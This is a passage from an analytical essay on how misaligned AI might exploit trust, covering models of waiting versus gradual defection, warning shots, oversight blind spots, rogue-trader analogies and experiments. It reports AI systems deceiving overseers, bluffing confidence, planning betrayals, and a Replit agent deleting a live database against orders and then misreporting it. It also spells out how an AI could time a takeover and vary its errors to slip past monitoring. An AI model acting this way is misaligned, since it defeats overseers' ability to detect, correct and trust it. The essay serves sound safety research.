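A more patient agent waits longer before a single attempt, but it also gains more from gradual exploitation, because it does best with smaller deviations that last longer. Replacement ends a run of small deviations just as it ends a wait, so *k* can take the place of the discount rate in the earlier model of steady gains. The total gain is then proportional to 1/√*k*. The table compares how the value of each plan rises as *k* falls, again starting from a 1 percent chance of success and a prize of fixed value.

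| *k* per year | Value of waiting for a single attempt, relative to *k* = 1.5 | Value of gradual exploitation, relative to *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 5.5 |
| 0.005 | 53 | 17 |

At first, greater patience raises the value of the single attempt far more than that of gradual exploitation. A weak, impatient agent would have to act before it had much chance of success, so it may do better with small breaches. A lower risk of replacement could lead it to behave well and wait instead. Below a *k* of about 0.05, the single attempt is already worth most of what certain success would be, so further patience adds little, while gradual exploitation keeps getting more valuable. But if success brought permanent control, the prize would be worth more to an agent that discounted the future less, and the single attempt would keep its advantage.

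The agent's present strength also matters. If an agent already has a 50 percent chance of success and *k* is 0.5, its plan is worth 57 percent as much to it as certain success. If *k* is 1.5, the agent would act at once, and its plan is worth 50 percent as much. Frequent replacement could therefore push a weak AI towards small breaches, but it would do little to make a single attempt less attractive to an AI that was already strong.

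## What overseers would see before it is too late

An AI that attempts a takeover at poor odds will probably fail, and its failure could alert people in time. AI safety researchers call this a warning shot, a visible, survivable failure or attempt that shows overseers an AI is misaligned. Whether to expect a warning shot depends on how much one attempt has in common with the next and on the odds of success at which AIs will act. The stopping model derives those odds from the AIs' patience and their risk of being replaced.

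### How many failures come first

Suppose different AIs make attempts one after another, each with an independent probability *p* of success. The expected number of failures before the first success is (1 − *p*)/*p*. In the last column of the table, each failure has a 50% chance of leading people to prevent all further attempts.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected failures before a success | Chance that some AI eventually succeeds |
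|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 10% |
| 25% | 3 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 | 67% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 86% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 97% |

The averages slightly understate the risk. If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, overseers can expect three failures before one succeeds, but there is a one in four chance that the first attempt succeeds and they get no warning. A better response to failures helps most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If 90 percent of failures led people to prevent further attempts, the chance of an eventual success would fall from 40 to 27 percent in the second row, but only from 86 to 77 percent in the fourth.

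Attempts by copies of one model are not independent. The copies share aims and blind spots, and given similar information they would decide to act at about the same time. If a thousand copies act together, they make one attempt. If that attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, overseers who would withdraw the model after a failure would see 0.75 failures on average, instead of the three they would see before a success if attempts were independent. A joint failure would at least be hard to ignore, and it would discredit every copy at once.

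### Could the first attempt be the one that succeeds?

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expected advanced AIs to be much alike. Training a model costs so much more than running it that most organisations would rather use a copy of the first advanced model than train their own. Competitors that did train their own would follow the same recipe to avoid an expensive failure, and each generation would help to build the next. If the first model were deceptive and its developers missed this, it and the models like it could wait for the best moment and defect together, in a way that people could not undo. Hubinger therefore thought a warning shot for deception was unlikely.

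A commenter on the post replied that the AIs as a group would have to jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated betrayal, without trying and getting caught in between. The commenter also doubted that similar algorithms would produce similar aims, since companies train their models further for very different jobs. The researcher Rohin Shah had made a related point in an interview with AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. If AI improves gradually, Shah said, systems will probably fail in less serious ways before any of them causes extinction, and people will presumably learn from those failures.

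Another participant defended Hubinger's conclusion by separating three abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work. All three could improve gradually. But if AIs learn to deceive people and judge their chances before they are able to take over, they will hold back until they can win, and their first attempt will succeed.

This seems right. In the stopping model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight even though its chance of success rises smoothly, so a sudden betrayal doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. But the argument depends on AIs becoming good at judging their chances early on, and that may be the hardest of the three abilities to acquire, because there is no record of AI takeovers to learn from, whereas an AI can practise deception on small matters.

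The critic agreed that a failed takeover might never precede a successful one, but asked why AIs would deceive people only about takeovers. One might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, for example. The critic gave rough probabilities for several kinds of warning, assuming no sudden jumps in ability and no solution to the problem by the time AIs could do such things:

- 90 percent for offences on the scale of embezzlement
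- 60 percent for something like secretly blowing up a building
- 20 percent for a failed attempt to take over the world.

The defender answered that people would punish the smaller offences, so an AI with larger plans would avoid them. Hubinger still expected no warning shots by default. He counted only obvious harm that a deployed model caused in the real world, which excludes deception found in a laboratory.

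Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different AIs in mind. The defender's answer fits an AI that wants lasting control, but not one that wants money or expects to be replaced next month. If misaligned AIs vary in their aims, some will probably embezzle. That would be strong evidence that training can produce hidden aims, but overseers would learn little from it about whether other AIs were waiting to defect.

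Responding to early warnings can even make the remaining AIs harder to assess. Suppose that, of ten misaligned models, eight are reckless and two are patient, and that developers find and fix 90 percent of the reckless ones but only 10 percent of the patient ones. On average, 0.8 reckless models and 1.8 patient ones remain. Visible misconduct falls by 90 percent, while the patient share of the misaligned models rises from 20 to 69 percent.

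### The most overconfident AI acts first

The best argument for expecting a warning is that AIs will misjudge their chances of success, and the ones that overestimate them most will act first. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose every AI has the same true chance of success, which rises over time, and each AI acts once it believes that chance has reached 75 percent. Their estimates are right on average but vary. When the true chance is 75 percent, about two thirds of the AIs estimate it at between 52 and 89 percent. The table gives the typical true chance when the first AI acts.

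| AIs that err independently | True chance when the first one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 11% |

With a hundred different AIs, the first attempt would probably fail, even if each AI meant to wait for good odds. But a thousand copies of one model would share the same error in judging those odds, so they belong in the top row. The number of separately trained models therefore matters far more than the number of copies in use, and it could be small if Hubinger is right about how alike the AIs will be.

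A failed attempt might also set off others. An AI that had been waiting would expect security to tighten, so it would have reason to act soon, as it would if it had just learned its retirement date. Overseers might then face several hurried attempts at once, each unlikely to succeed.

Developers' safeguards weaken this argument somewhat. If the safeguards stop the clumsiest attempts before anyone outside the company notices, the first attempt to get past them will come from a more capable AI and be more likely to succeed. The blocked attempts are also warnings, but only people inside the company see them, and their interest in selling the product may lead them to discount what they see.

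### Would failures grow from one generation to the next?

The argument resurfaced in 2025, after the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement compares testing an AI to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be safe as dictator of a country. The test isn't very good, because the townspeople can still stop Bob and he knows it. Tests of an AI that cannot yet overpower its overseers have the same weakness.

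An alignment researcher who disagreed argued that there will be many Bobs. Each generation of models does longer tasks with more autonomy than the last, as if Bob became mayor, then governor, and only then ruler of the country. Any tendency to act covertly might grow or shrink between generations, but only gradually, so people would see increasingly large failures well before any AI could take over. The tendency would go unnoticed only if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher did not think a good outcome was certain, since people might explain the failures away and miss many chances to fix the problem.

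The point about perfect concealment has some merit. If each generation had a 90 percent chance of hiding its aims, and the chances were independent, ten generations would all succeed only 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they would all succeed 90 percent of the time. But hiding is easier than it sounds for an AI that is waiting to defect, because it has no misdeeds to cover up and only needs to keep doing its job well. Overseers could still catch it if they can read its reasoning, or if it mistakes a staged opportunity to defect for a real one.

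Another participant described a case in which even careful study would not be enough. Suppose AIs above a certain level of ability can reliably conceal their scheming, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers can then study only the schemers too weak to hide, and methods that work on those have to keep working on more capable AIs, up to the ones that could take over. Schemers that are bad at hiding may also differ from the others in important ways, such as being more impulsive.

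The reputation models suggest that a patient AI whose aims conflict with its overseers' will behave steadily until it has the power to win and then change its behaviour, since nothing else about it has to change. The models give no reason to think that all misaligned AIs will be patient, so it is reasonable to expect visible failures from the impatient ones. It would be a mistake to treat a decline in those failures as evidence about the patient ones.

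Commercial pressure makes that mistake more likely. A developer that finds a model deceiving its users may not be able to afford to keep it off the market until someone understands the cause. The developer will be tempted to train the model until the deception is rare enough to tolerate, release it, and move on to a more capable one. After each round, the remaining failures are fewer and harder to detect.

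### Evidence that never amounts to an event

With gradual exploitation, overseers have plenty of evidence but may never be prompted to act on it. Suppose an organisation initially puts the chance that its AI is exploiting its trust at one in a thousand. It then receives 100 independent reports of odd behaviour, each 1.1 times as likely if the AI is exploiting its trust as if it is not. No single report would justify an investigation, but together they multiply the odds by about 14,000 and raise the probability to 93 percent.

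Several reports of odd behaviour are much stronger evidence of misalignment than one report only if they are independent. If they all come from one confusing instruction, they are worth little more than a single report. Somebody has to collect the reports and work out which have a common cause, but in most organisations they would go to different teams that each close their own ticket.

Overseers can also lose track of what normal looks like. A company might compare its AI's error rate with the previous quarter's and investigate any rise of 10 percent or more. If the rate rises by 5 percent a quarter, it doubles in about three and a half years without triggering an investigation. Comparing each quarter with a fixed starting point would catch the same rise in its second quarter, though the company would then have to allow for changes in the work.

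Meanwhile the company comes to depend on the AI. Suppose it should withdraw the AI when the expected harm, meaning the probability of exploitation times the harm it would cause, exceeds the cost of withdrawal. At first the harm is 100, the probability is 1 percent and the cost is 2, so the company keeps the AI. Some years later the probability has risen to 10 percent, but the company has dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand, so withdrawal would now cost 20. The expected harm has grown from 1 to 10 but is still only half the cost. The company could make a defensible decision every year and never find withdrawal worthwhile.

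### A scale for warnings

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes tracking such evidence with a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of an unintended goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Documented evidence that one of these is happening counts as an indication, and the indications determine a warning level.

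| Level | What overseers have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
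| 5 | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

The institute concludes that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, academic research and real use. That would put the world at level 2 or higher. The institute also acknowledges that there is no hard evidence yet that AI could lead to a loss of control, so it wants a common scale for weaker evidence.

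The scale works better for gradual exploitation than for sudden defection. A patient AI would add nothing to the count until it acted, so the reading could go from 2 to 5 in a day. Gradual exploitation should raise the reading step by step, but the reading moves from 2 to 3 only if someone recognises that scattered incidents form a pattern. An agent exploiting noise would try to prevent that, for example by varying the kind of error it made.

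### What people learned from real incidents

In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and threatened or insulted users. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and public attention moved on. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* recalls the writer Gwern's reaction to the episode, which was that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who already worried about misalignment saw Sydney as a warning, while others saw a minor bug with an easy fix.

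In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered and agreed with users so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that its usual tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It promised to add one, and to let behavioural concerns block a release even when the measurements looked good. Nothing suggests that the model had hidden aims, but the useful evidence was a vague impression to which OpenAI gave less weight than the good test results. Gradual exploitation might leave no better evidence.

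In July a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate test databases from live ones and to offer a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything. The company had learned that telling an agent not to change something is less reliable than restricting its access. On the institute's scale this looks like an isolated incident, which is level 2, although it also caused measurable harm, which is level 4.

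Replit could make those changes without finding out whether the false report was a deception or a mistake, because restricting access works in either case. But restricting access doesn't show whether the same cause is present in other systems, and people would have to learn that from an incident for it to serve as a warning shot.

Larger disasters don't reliably settle such questions either. The Chernobyl accident set back nuclear power for decades, but after COVID-19 many Americans became more hostile to vaccines. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the vaccine example to argue against hopes that a catastrophe would make people respond sensibly.

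Overseers could reduce later disputes by deciding in advance how they will respond to particular observations. A company might commit to suspending an AI's access to live systems if the AI conceals an unauthorised action in three separate deployments, and to restoring access only after an outside investigation. It would make this decision before knowing which product was at stake or how much the suspension would cost. The company would also have to guard against exaggeration, since people who badly want a warning may overstate an ambiguous failure or even provoke one, and each false alarm makes the next real one easier to dismiss.

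## Rogue traders and long-running frauds

Nick Leeson, Toshihide Iguchi and Bernard Madoff each hid losses from their employers or investors for years behind a good record, until the deception ended abruptly. The harm had been building up all that time, though from outside each case looked like a sudden betrayal. None of the three men seems to have planned the ending.

### Nick Leeson at Barings

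In 1992 Leeson became general manager and head trader of a small Singapore subsidiary of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. He was authorised to do arbitrage, which meant buying a contract on one exchange and selling the same contract on another where the price was slightly higher. The two positions cancel out, so arbitrage carries little risk. Leeson also ran the back office, which records and settles trades, so he controlled the records of his own trading.

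That July he opened an error account numbered 88888 and had a consultant remove it from the daily reports to London. He used it for unauthorized bets and lost money almost from the start. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, reproduces the official inquiry's comparison of his reported and actual results.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual result | Hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
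| 1992 | – | −£2m | £2m |
| 1993 | £8.8m | −£21m | £23m |
| 1994 | £28.5m | −£185m | £208m |
| January–February 1995 | £18.6m | −£619m | £827m |

Leeson only had to hide the loss on the dates when somebody checked. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later lawsuit, describes how he did it. He recorded a payment that arrived on 1 October 1992 as if it had arrived the day before. From February 1993 he made false entries at the end of most months to bring the account to zero, and reversed them the next day. The court found that the auditors' procedure would have caught any unauthorised trading not concealed by a false zero balance. It still found the auditors negligent, partly for accepting his explanation of the October payment. An unannounced check in the middle of a month would probably have exposed him.

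His invented profits made such a check less likely. The subsidiary's reported profits rose from S$2 million in 1992 to S$20 million in 1993, and Tony Shale wrote in *Euromoney* that this protected Leeson from outside interference. Yet a business with almost no risk shouldn't earn that much. According to Hansard (1995), Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's finance minister, told parliament that the inquiry thought the profits should have made managers suspicious long before the collapse.

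Barings had plainer warnings too. In August 1994 its internal auditors called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four duties, but he kept all four. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to complain of a $116 million shortfall in account 88888, and Leeson's superior let him draft the reply. Staff in London noticed that on most days he split his requests for dollar funding exactly in half between clients and the bank, a pattern that genuine positions could hardly have produced. The group treasurer distrusted the figures but blamed poor bookkeeping.

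Leeson had also sold options that would make money only if the Japanese stock market stayed calm. After an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, the market fell and he bet heavily on a recovery. Between 27 January and 22 February he increased his main position from about 27,000 contracts to 55,000. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) points out that Barings might have survived the loss as it stood at the end of 1994, since the group had about £350 million of capital. In early February Leeson had won back everything he had lost since New Year, but the £208 million loss from earlier years remained, and he kept betting. Most of the year's net loss came in the next few weeks, and a quarter of the gross losses came on a single day. He fled Singapore, and administrators took over the bank on 26 February.

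### Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa

Iguchi spent eight years handling paperwork for government-bond trades at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank. When he became a trader in 1984, the office was so small that he still kept the books, according to Time's *A Blown Billion*. Accounts of his first wrongdoing differ. He told a court that he had tried to hide a $50,000 loss in 1983, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, while his lawyer spoke of a $200,000 loss in 1984. Either way, he tried to win the money back with unauthorized trades, and covered further losses by selling bonds that belonged to the bank and its customers.

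By 1995 he had made about 30,000 unauthorised trades, roughly eleven per working day, and lost $1.1 billion. A loss of $200,000 has to more than double every year on average to reach that size in 11 years.

Daiwa put Iguchi in charge of its US Treasury bond operations in 1986. In November 1992 and again a year later, American regulators told the bank to tighten its controls, according to the *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*. They also objected to Iguchi both trading and keeping the accounts. But Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan later admitted that examiners had not focused on the possibility that this double role was hiding misconduct, the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995) reported. Prosecutors said the branch had also deceived examiners by disguising a trading floor as a storage room during audits.

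In July 1995, Iguchi confessed in a letter to the bank's president. The US government alleged that senior executives then discussed how to keep the loss from regulators, according to American Banker's *Daiwa Said to Cover Up $1B Trading Loss*, and the bank did not tell the Federal Reserve until 18 September. In the meantime, the bank let Iguchi sell more securities two or three times to pay the interest that the owners of the missing bonds still expected. Hiding the loss required money even after he confessed, and by then his overseers had their own reasons to keep hiding it.

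### Bernard Madoff

Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, managed other people's money while also running a legitimate trading firm. When he pleaded guilty in March 2009, he told the court that his fraud had begun in the early 1990s, when a recession made it hard to deliver the returns his clients expected. He said he had expected it to end quickly. The trustee who recovered money for the victims thought the fraud had begun earlier.

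Madoff claimed to be trading shares and options, but he put clients' deposits in a bank account and paid withdrawals from it, an arrangement known as a Ponzi scheme. His statements showed gains of roughly 10 percent a year, and their steadiness attracted more clients but also aroused suspicion. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, found that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. In 2006 its investigators obtained the number of the account where a clearing house would have held his clients' shares. Madoff expected them to ask the clearing house what the account held, which would have immediately produced conclusive evidence of the fraud, but they never followed up.

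During the financial crisis of 2008, clients asked for about $7 billion back, but Madoff had only a few hundred million left. He confessed to his sons that December, and they told the authorities. At the time, his clients' statements showed balances totaling about $65 billion. They had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of their own money, and the rest had never existed.

### Why a hidden loss grows

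An agent that exploits trust under noise chooses the size of each deviation afresh, so it can stop or take less whenever its reputation is at risk. Someone hiding a loss can't do that, because each new false report has to cover the whole earlier loss plus anything added since.

A Ponzi scheme that credits clients with 10 percent a year doubles what it owes in about 7.3 years, since 1.1^7.3 ≈ 2. Suppose clients deposit 100 and the scheme earns nothing. At the end of each year it credits them with 10 percent, and they withdraw 5 percent of what their statements show.

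| Years since the start | Clients' statements show | Cash left | Share of balances that clients could withdraw next year before the cash ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 91% |
| 5 | 125 | 70 | 51% |
| 10 | 155 | 32 | 19% |
| 13 | 177 | 6 | 3% |

The scheme fails in its fourteenth year even if nothing unusual happens, and would fail in its eleventh if clients asked to withdraw a fifth of their money at once. Clients would see no change in their statements before the failure, because the scheme pays every withdrawal in full until its money runs out.

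New deposits delay the collapse, but the scheme then owes 10 percent a year on those too. To keep its cash at 100, it would need 5.5 in new deposits in the first year and 87 in the thirtieth.

A trader who doubles his bets gets into trouble faster. Suppose he stakes £1 million on a coin toss and doubles the stake after every loss. The first win puts him £1 million ahead, however many losses came before it. Ten losses in a row leave him £1,023 million down, three quarters of it from the last two tosses. Leeson did not follow so strict a rule, but he too made about three quarters of his losses in the last two months of a deception that lasted two and a half years.

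Doubling the bet to recover a hidden loss makes sense for a rogue trader, though not for the bank. Once the loss is large enough to end his career and send him to prison, doubling it does him little further harm, while a win would erase it. An AI that is about to be retired is in much the same position if it has nothing to lose from a gamble with poor odds.

A hidden gain can have a similar effect. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, ended 2007 with about €1.4 billion in profit that he couldn't report without revealing the size of his bets. He hid it and bet again, and the bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed his positions in January 2008.

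### How long ordinary frauds last

Famous cases are not typical. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds that employees, managers and owners commit against their own organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median duration was 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000.

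| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Losses come to about $8,000 to $11,000 a month for frauds of up to four years, using the middle of each range. Frauds of three to four years cost about four times as much as those of 7 to 12 months. If losses had doubled every year, as Iguchi's did on average, they would have cost about seven times as much. These figures compare different frauds, so they don't show how any one fraud grew, but they suggest that most occupational fraud is fairly steady theft, with no compounding debt to make it collapse.

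Such frauds usually end because somebody notices. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. An AI that works mainly with copies of itself might have no colleague inclined to report it. Internal audits found 15 percent of the frauds and management reviews 13 percent, while only about 1 percent came to light through a confession, as Iguchi's and Madoff's did. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees.

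The survey can't include frauds that nobody found, and ACFE says that its data do not represent all cases. The true median duration could therefore be much longer than 12 months. If 40 of every 100 frauds stayed hidden and all of those ran for more than three years, the median for all 100 would be between two and three years.

Hidden losses also probably end in disaster less often than the known cases suggest, because some are never detected. In the coin-tossing example, 1,023 of every 1,024 traders win before their tenth loss. Those who stop after that win have recovered the hidden loss, and nobody hears about it.

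### Double agents

A deception can also be fragile without any debt. *Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models a double agent whom two rival intelligence organisations have each coerced into serving them. The agent survives only within a "corridor of survival", the range of beliefs in which both organisations want to continue the arrangement. One organisation keeps learning about the agent from what it can trace and from how hard the agent works, since different types of agent put in different amounts of effort.

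They prove that the arrangement must collapse because beliefs keep changing, cooperation unravels backwards from the known end of the game, and the risk of exposure compounds. Even a low monthly risk becomes large over time. An agent with a 5 percent chance of exposure each month has a 54 percent chance of surviving a year but only a 5 percent chance of surviving five years. In an extension with more than two agencies, the arrangement's expected duration falls exponentially as the number of rivals grows.

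This inevitability comes partly from the game's fixed last period. It is also little help in predicting when the end will come. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer whose case Galiani and Mettola La Giglia count as consistent with their predictions, spied for the Soviet Union for almost three decades. An AI with aims of its own would be in a stronger position than a double agent, because it has no second master demanding results and can put off serving its own aims for as long as it likes.

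### Does an AI's deception create a debt?

Some misconduct by an AI would take continued effort to hide. If an AI reports the results of a test it never ran, its later results have to agree with the invented ones, and the more people build on them, the more it has to falsify. A secret copy of an AI needs computing power for as long as it runs, and whoever is billed for that power could notice the charge.

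But an AI that keeps a permission it no longer needs, or makes a log slightly less detailed, has no debts or losses to cover afterwards, so the deviation needn't grow. Overseers who expect hidden misconduct to come to light eventually, because Madoff's and Leeson's did, might never discover it.

The traders may also have differed from a patiently scheming AI. The Independent reported that Iguchi's lawyer said his client had acted to save face, gained nothing and lost control of the lie. Madoff gave a similar account of how his fraud began. Both men had an obvious interest in saying so, and the Barings inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives. If they were telling the truth, they resembled Phelan's governments, which are sincere until they change, more than a schemer that imitates honesty from the start. Leeson also risked his position on bets in his first month, which a patient schemer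 would hardly have done. The cases are better evidence about an AI that makes a mistake and hides it, which requires no long-term plan.

The comparison with dishonest employees already influences advice on managing AI. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. His reason was that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, not that models are malicious. Companies already give powerful insiders an identity, limit their privileges and log what they do. Nadella wants them to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", with controls outside the model, tamper-proof records of its actions and audits that don't depend on it,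 so that no model checks its own work.

Those rules don't depend on knowing anyone's motives, and they would have stopped Leeson and Iguchi from keeping their own books. Nadella's emergency brake, which would let an authorised person halt a model mid-task, is less useful against concealment. Barings could have stopped Leeson at any time, but its managers saw no reason to and sent him more money.

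Banks also make traders take leave so that somebody else has to handle their accounts. ACFE lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs with the highest median losses, at $250,000. A company could similarly give an AI's work to an unrelated model for two weeks and check for discrepancies. Such a handover would probably have exposed Leeson, who had to falsify his books every month. It would be much less likely to expose an AI that had made one small change and never needed to touch it again.

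## What training and experiments show about AI systems

Researchers can put an AI model in the same position thousands of times and choose what its overseer believes, which is impossible with a historical case such as the collapse of Barings. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of how a model uses its reputation when the overseer sees only noisy results.

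### Claiming confidence to win work

In the game, an overseer has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which takes effort worth 0.5, or pay an AI agent 0.1 to try. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it (an 85 percent chance of success) or hard (15 percent), and reports either high or low confidence. If the chance of success is *p*, delegating gives the overseer *p* − 0.1 on average, while doing the task herself gives her 0.5, so she wants to delegate only when *p* is above 60 percent. The agent gets its fee whether it succeeds or fails.

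An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it more over two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, with 80 percent of tasks being easy for able agents and only 20 percent for the others. The overseer does not know whether an agent is honest or able, and she sees a task's result only if she delegates the task. Bluffing about a hard task is a form of gradual exploitation because an honest agent's confident reports also fail 15 percent of the time, so a single failure does not prove that the agent bluffed.

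Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium. Suppose the overseer thinks the agent has a 50 percent chance of being honest and a 50 percent chance of being able, and expects even strategic agents to tell the truth. If the agent reports confidently and then fails, she assumes it made an honest mistake, so her probability that it is honest stays at 50 percent. Her probability that it is able rises to 80 percent despite the failure, because the confident report suggests that it finds many tasks easy. Bluffing would therefore earn the agent a fee now and a better reputation later. If the overseer instead expects strategic agents to bluff about every hard task, the same failure lowers her probability that the agent is honest to 13 percent, and she stops delegating.

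How often a strategic agent should bluff depends on whether trust would survive a failure. If it would, the agent loses nothing by bluffing and should always do so. If one failure would end trust, bluffing earns the agent one fee now but carries an 85 percent chance of losing the next one. In that case, the agent should always bluff if it puts more than about 46 percent of the total weight on the current round, and only some of the time if it puts less.

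### What the model did

The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it that it was strategic and able, and gave it its exact chance of success, so an inflated report could not be an honest mistake. They combined 25 sets of overseer beliefs with four weights on the current round to make 100 situations, and presented each kind of task 20 times in each situation. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks and 98 percent of the easy ones. In the 64 situations where its report could affect its payoff, it bluffed about 61 percent of the time. The table compares its bluffing in those situations with the theory's predictions.

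| Weight on the current round | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure: predicted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust survives a failure: observed | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| One failure ends trust: predicted | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| One failure ends trust: observed | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

The close match in the last two rows is partly a coincidence. The predicted 57 percent is an average of rates that run from 14 to 93 percent, depending on the overseer's beliefs, while the model's rates stayed between 52 and 62 percent. The model bluffed more once the current round mattered enough, as the theory predicts for an agent whose reputation is at risk, but it also did so when its reputation was safe.

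The model bluffed less than a perfectly strategic agent would have, largely because it thought trust was harder to win and easier to lose than it was. When the overseer was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model put the chance of delegation at 68 percent on average. When the next fee was guaranteed whatever the model did, it expected to receive only 44 percent of that fee. Its choices were consistent with these mistakes. When it expected one report to pay more than the other, it chose that report 95 percent of the time. A model that understood its overseer better would presumably bluff more.

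Even this restrained bluffing greatly reduces what the overseer gains by delegating. Delegating an easy task gains her 0.25 compared with doing it herself, while delegating a hard one loses her 0.45, so each successful bluff cancels the gain from almost two delegated easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues calculate that an overseer who believed the model's reports would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. An overseer who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would still lose about 48 percent, because its reports no longer contain the information she needs. The calculation uses the model's measured behaviour for the first round and assumes that a strategic agent always bluffs in the second.

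The model also bluffed when it had to judge its own chances of being right. On multiple-choice mathematics questions outside the game, it averaged 82 percent confidence and 73 percent accuracy. On the same questions inside the game, its confidence rose to 86 percent and its accuracy fell to about 67 percent, for reasons the experiment doesn't show. The gap between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones fell by about half, from 28.5 to 13.9 percentage points.

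These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers phrased the instructions. Across five versions, the rate of bluffing ranged from 56 to 86 percent, and the main results come from the version with the lowest rate. When the researchers asked only for a confidence report, the model responded to the weight on the current round but not to its reputation for honesty. When they also asked it to predict the overseer's response, the pattern reversed, so it's hard to attribute a settled strategy to the model. The experiment also recorded only first-round reports, so it can't show whether a model would build trust over a long period in order to betray it once.

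### Looking for a sudden turn

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, ran a programme on hidden malicious behaviour in AI models that included an attempt to produce Bostrom's treacherous turn. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt. The team used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They put agents in simple environments with an observer, which was either a signal or another agent, and arranged the rewards so that a treacherous turn would be rewarded. No agent developed one, but the team could easily plant similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or by training an agent to imitate examples of it.

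This is only mildly reassuring. The programme's final report describes the attempt in one paragraph, without numbers, and the agents were far simpler than current language models. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour an agent has already tried, and an agent that learns by trial and error may never try a long period of good behaviour followed by a betrayal. The AI in Bostrom's story doesn't need to practise because it works out the advantage of waiting by reasoning. The planted turns do show that a network can carry such behaviour once it has been planted, and the programme found no reliable way to remove planted behaviour completely without harming the model's normal performance.

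Language models can at least plan a betrayal. In January 2026 an experimenter had four models play 162 games of So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. Players have to form alliances to survive and break them to win. In short games of about 17 turns, gpt-oss-120b won 67 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9 percent. In long games of about 54 turns, Gemini won 90 percent and gpt-oss-120b won 10 percent.

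Gemini usually betrayed its allies by offering to look after their chips in an "alliance bank", which it later closed. It never proposed the bank when all four players were copies of Gemini. The copies took turns instead, and each won about a quarter of the games. A short test, or one against only copies of itself, would have missed Gemini's skill at betrayal. But players must betray others to win, so the games show that a model can build trust and then exploit it, not that it would do so when given real work.

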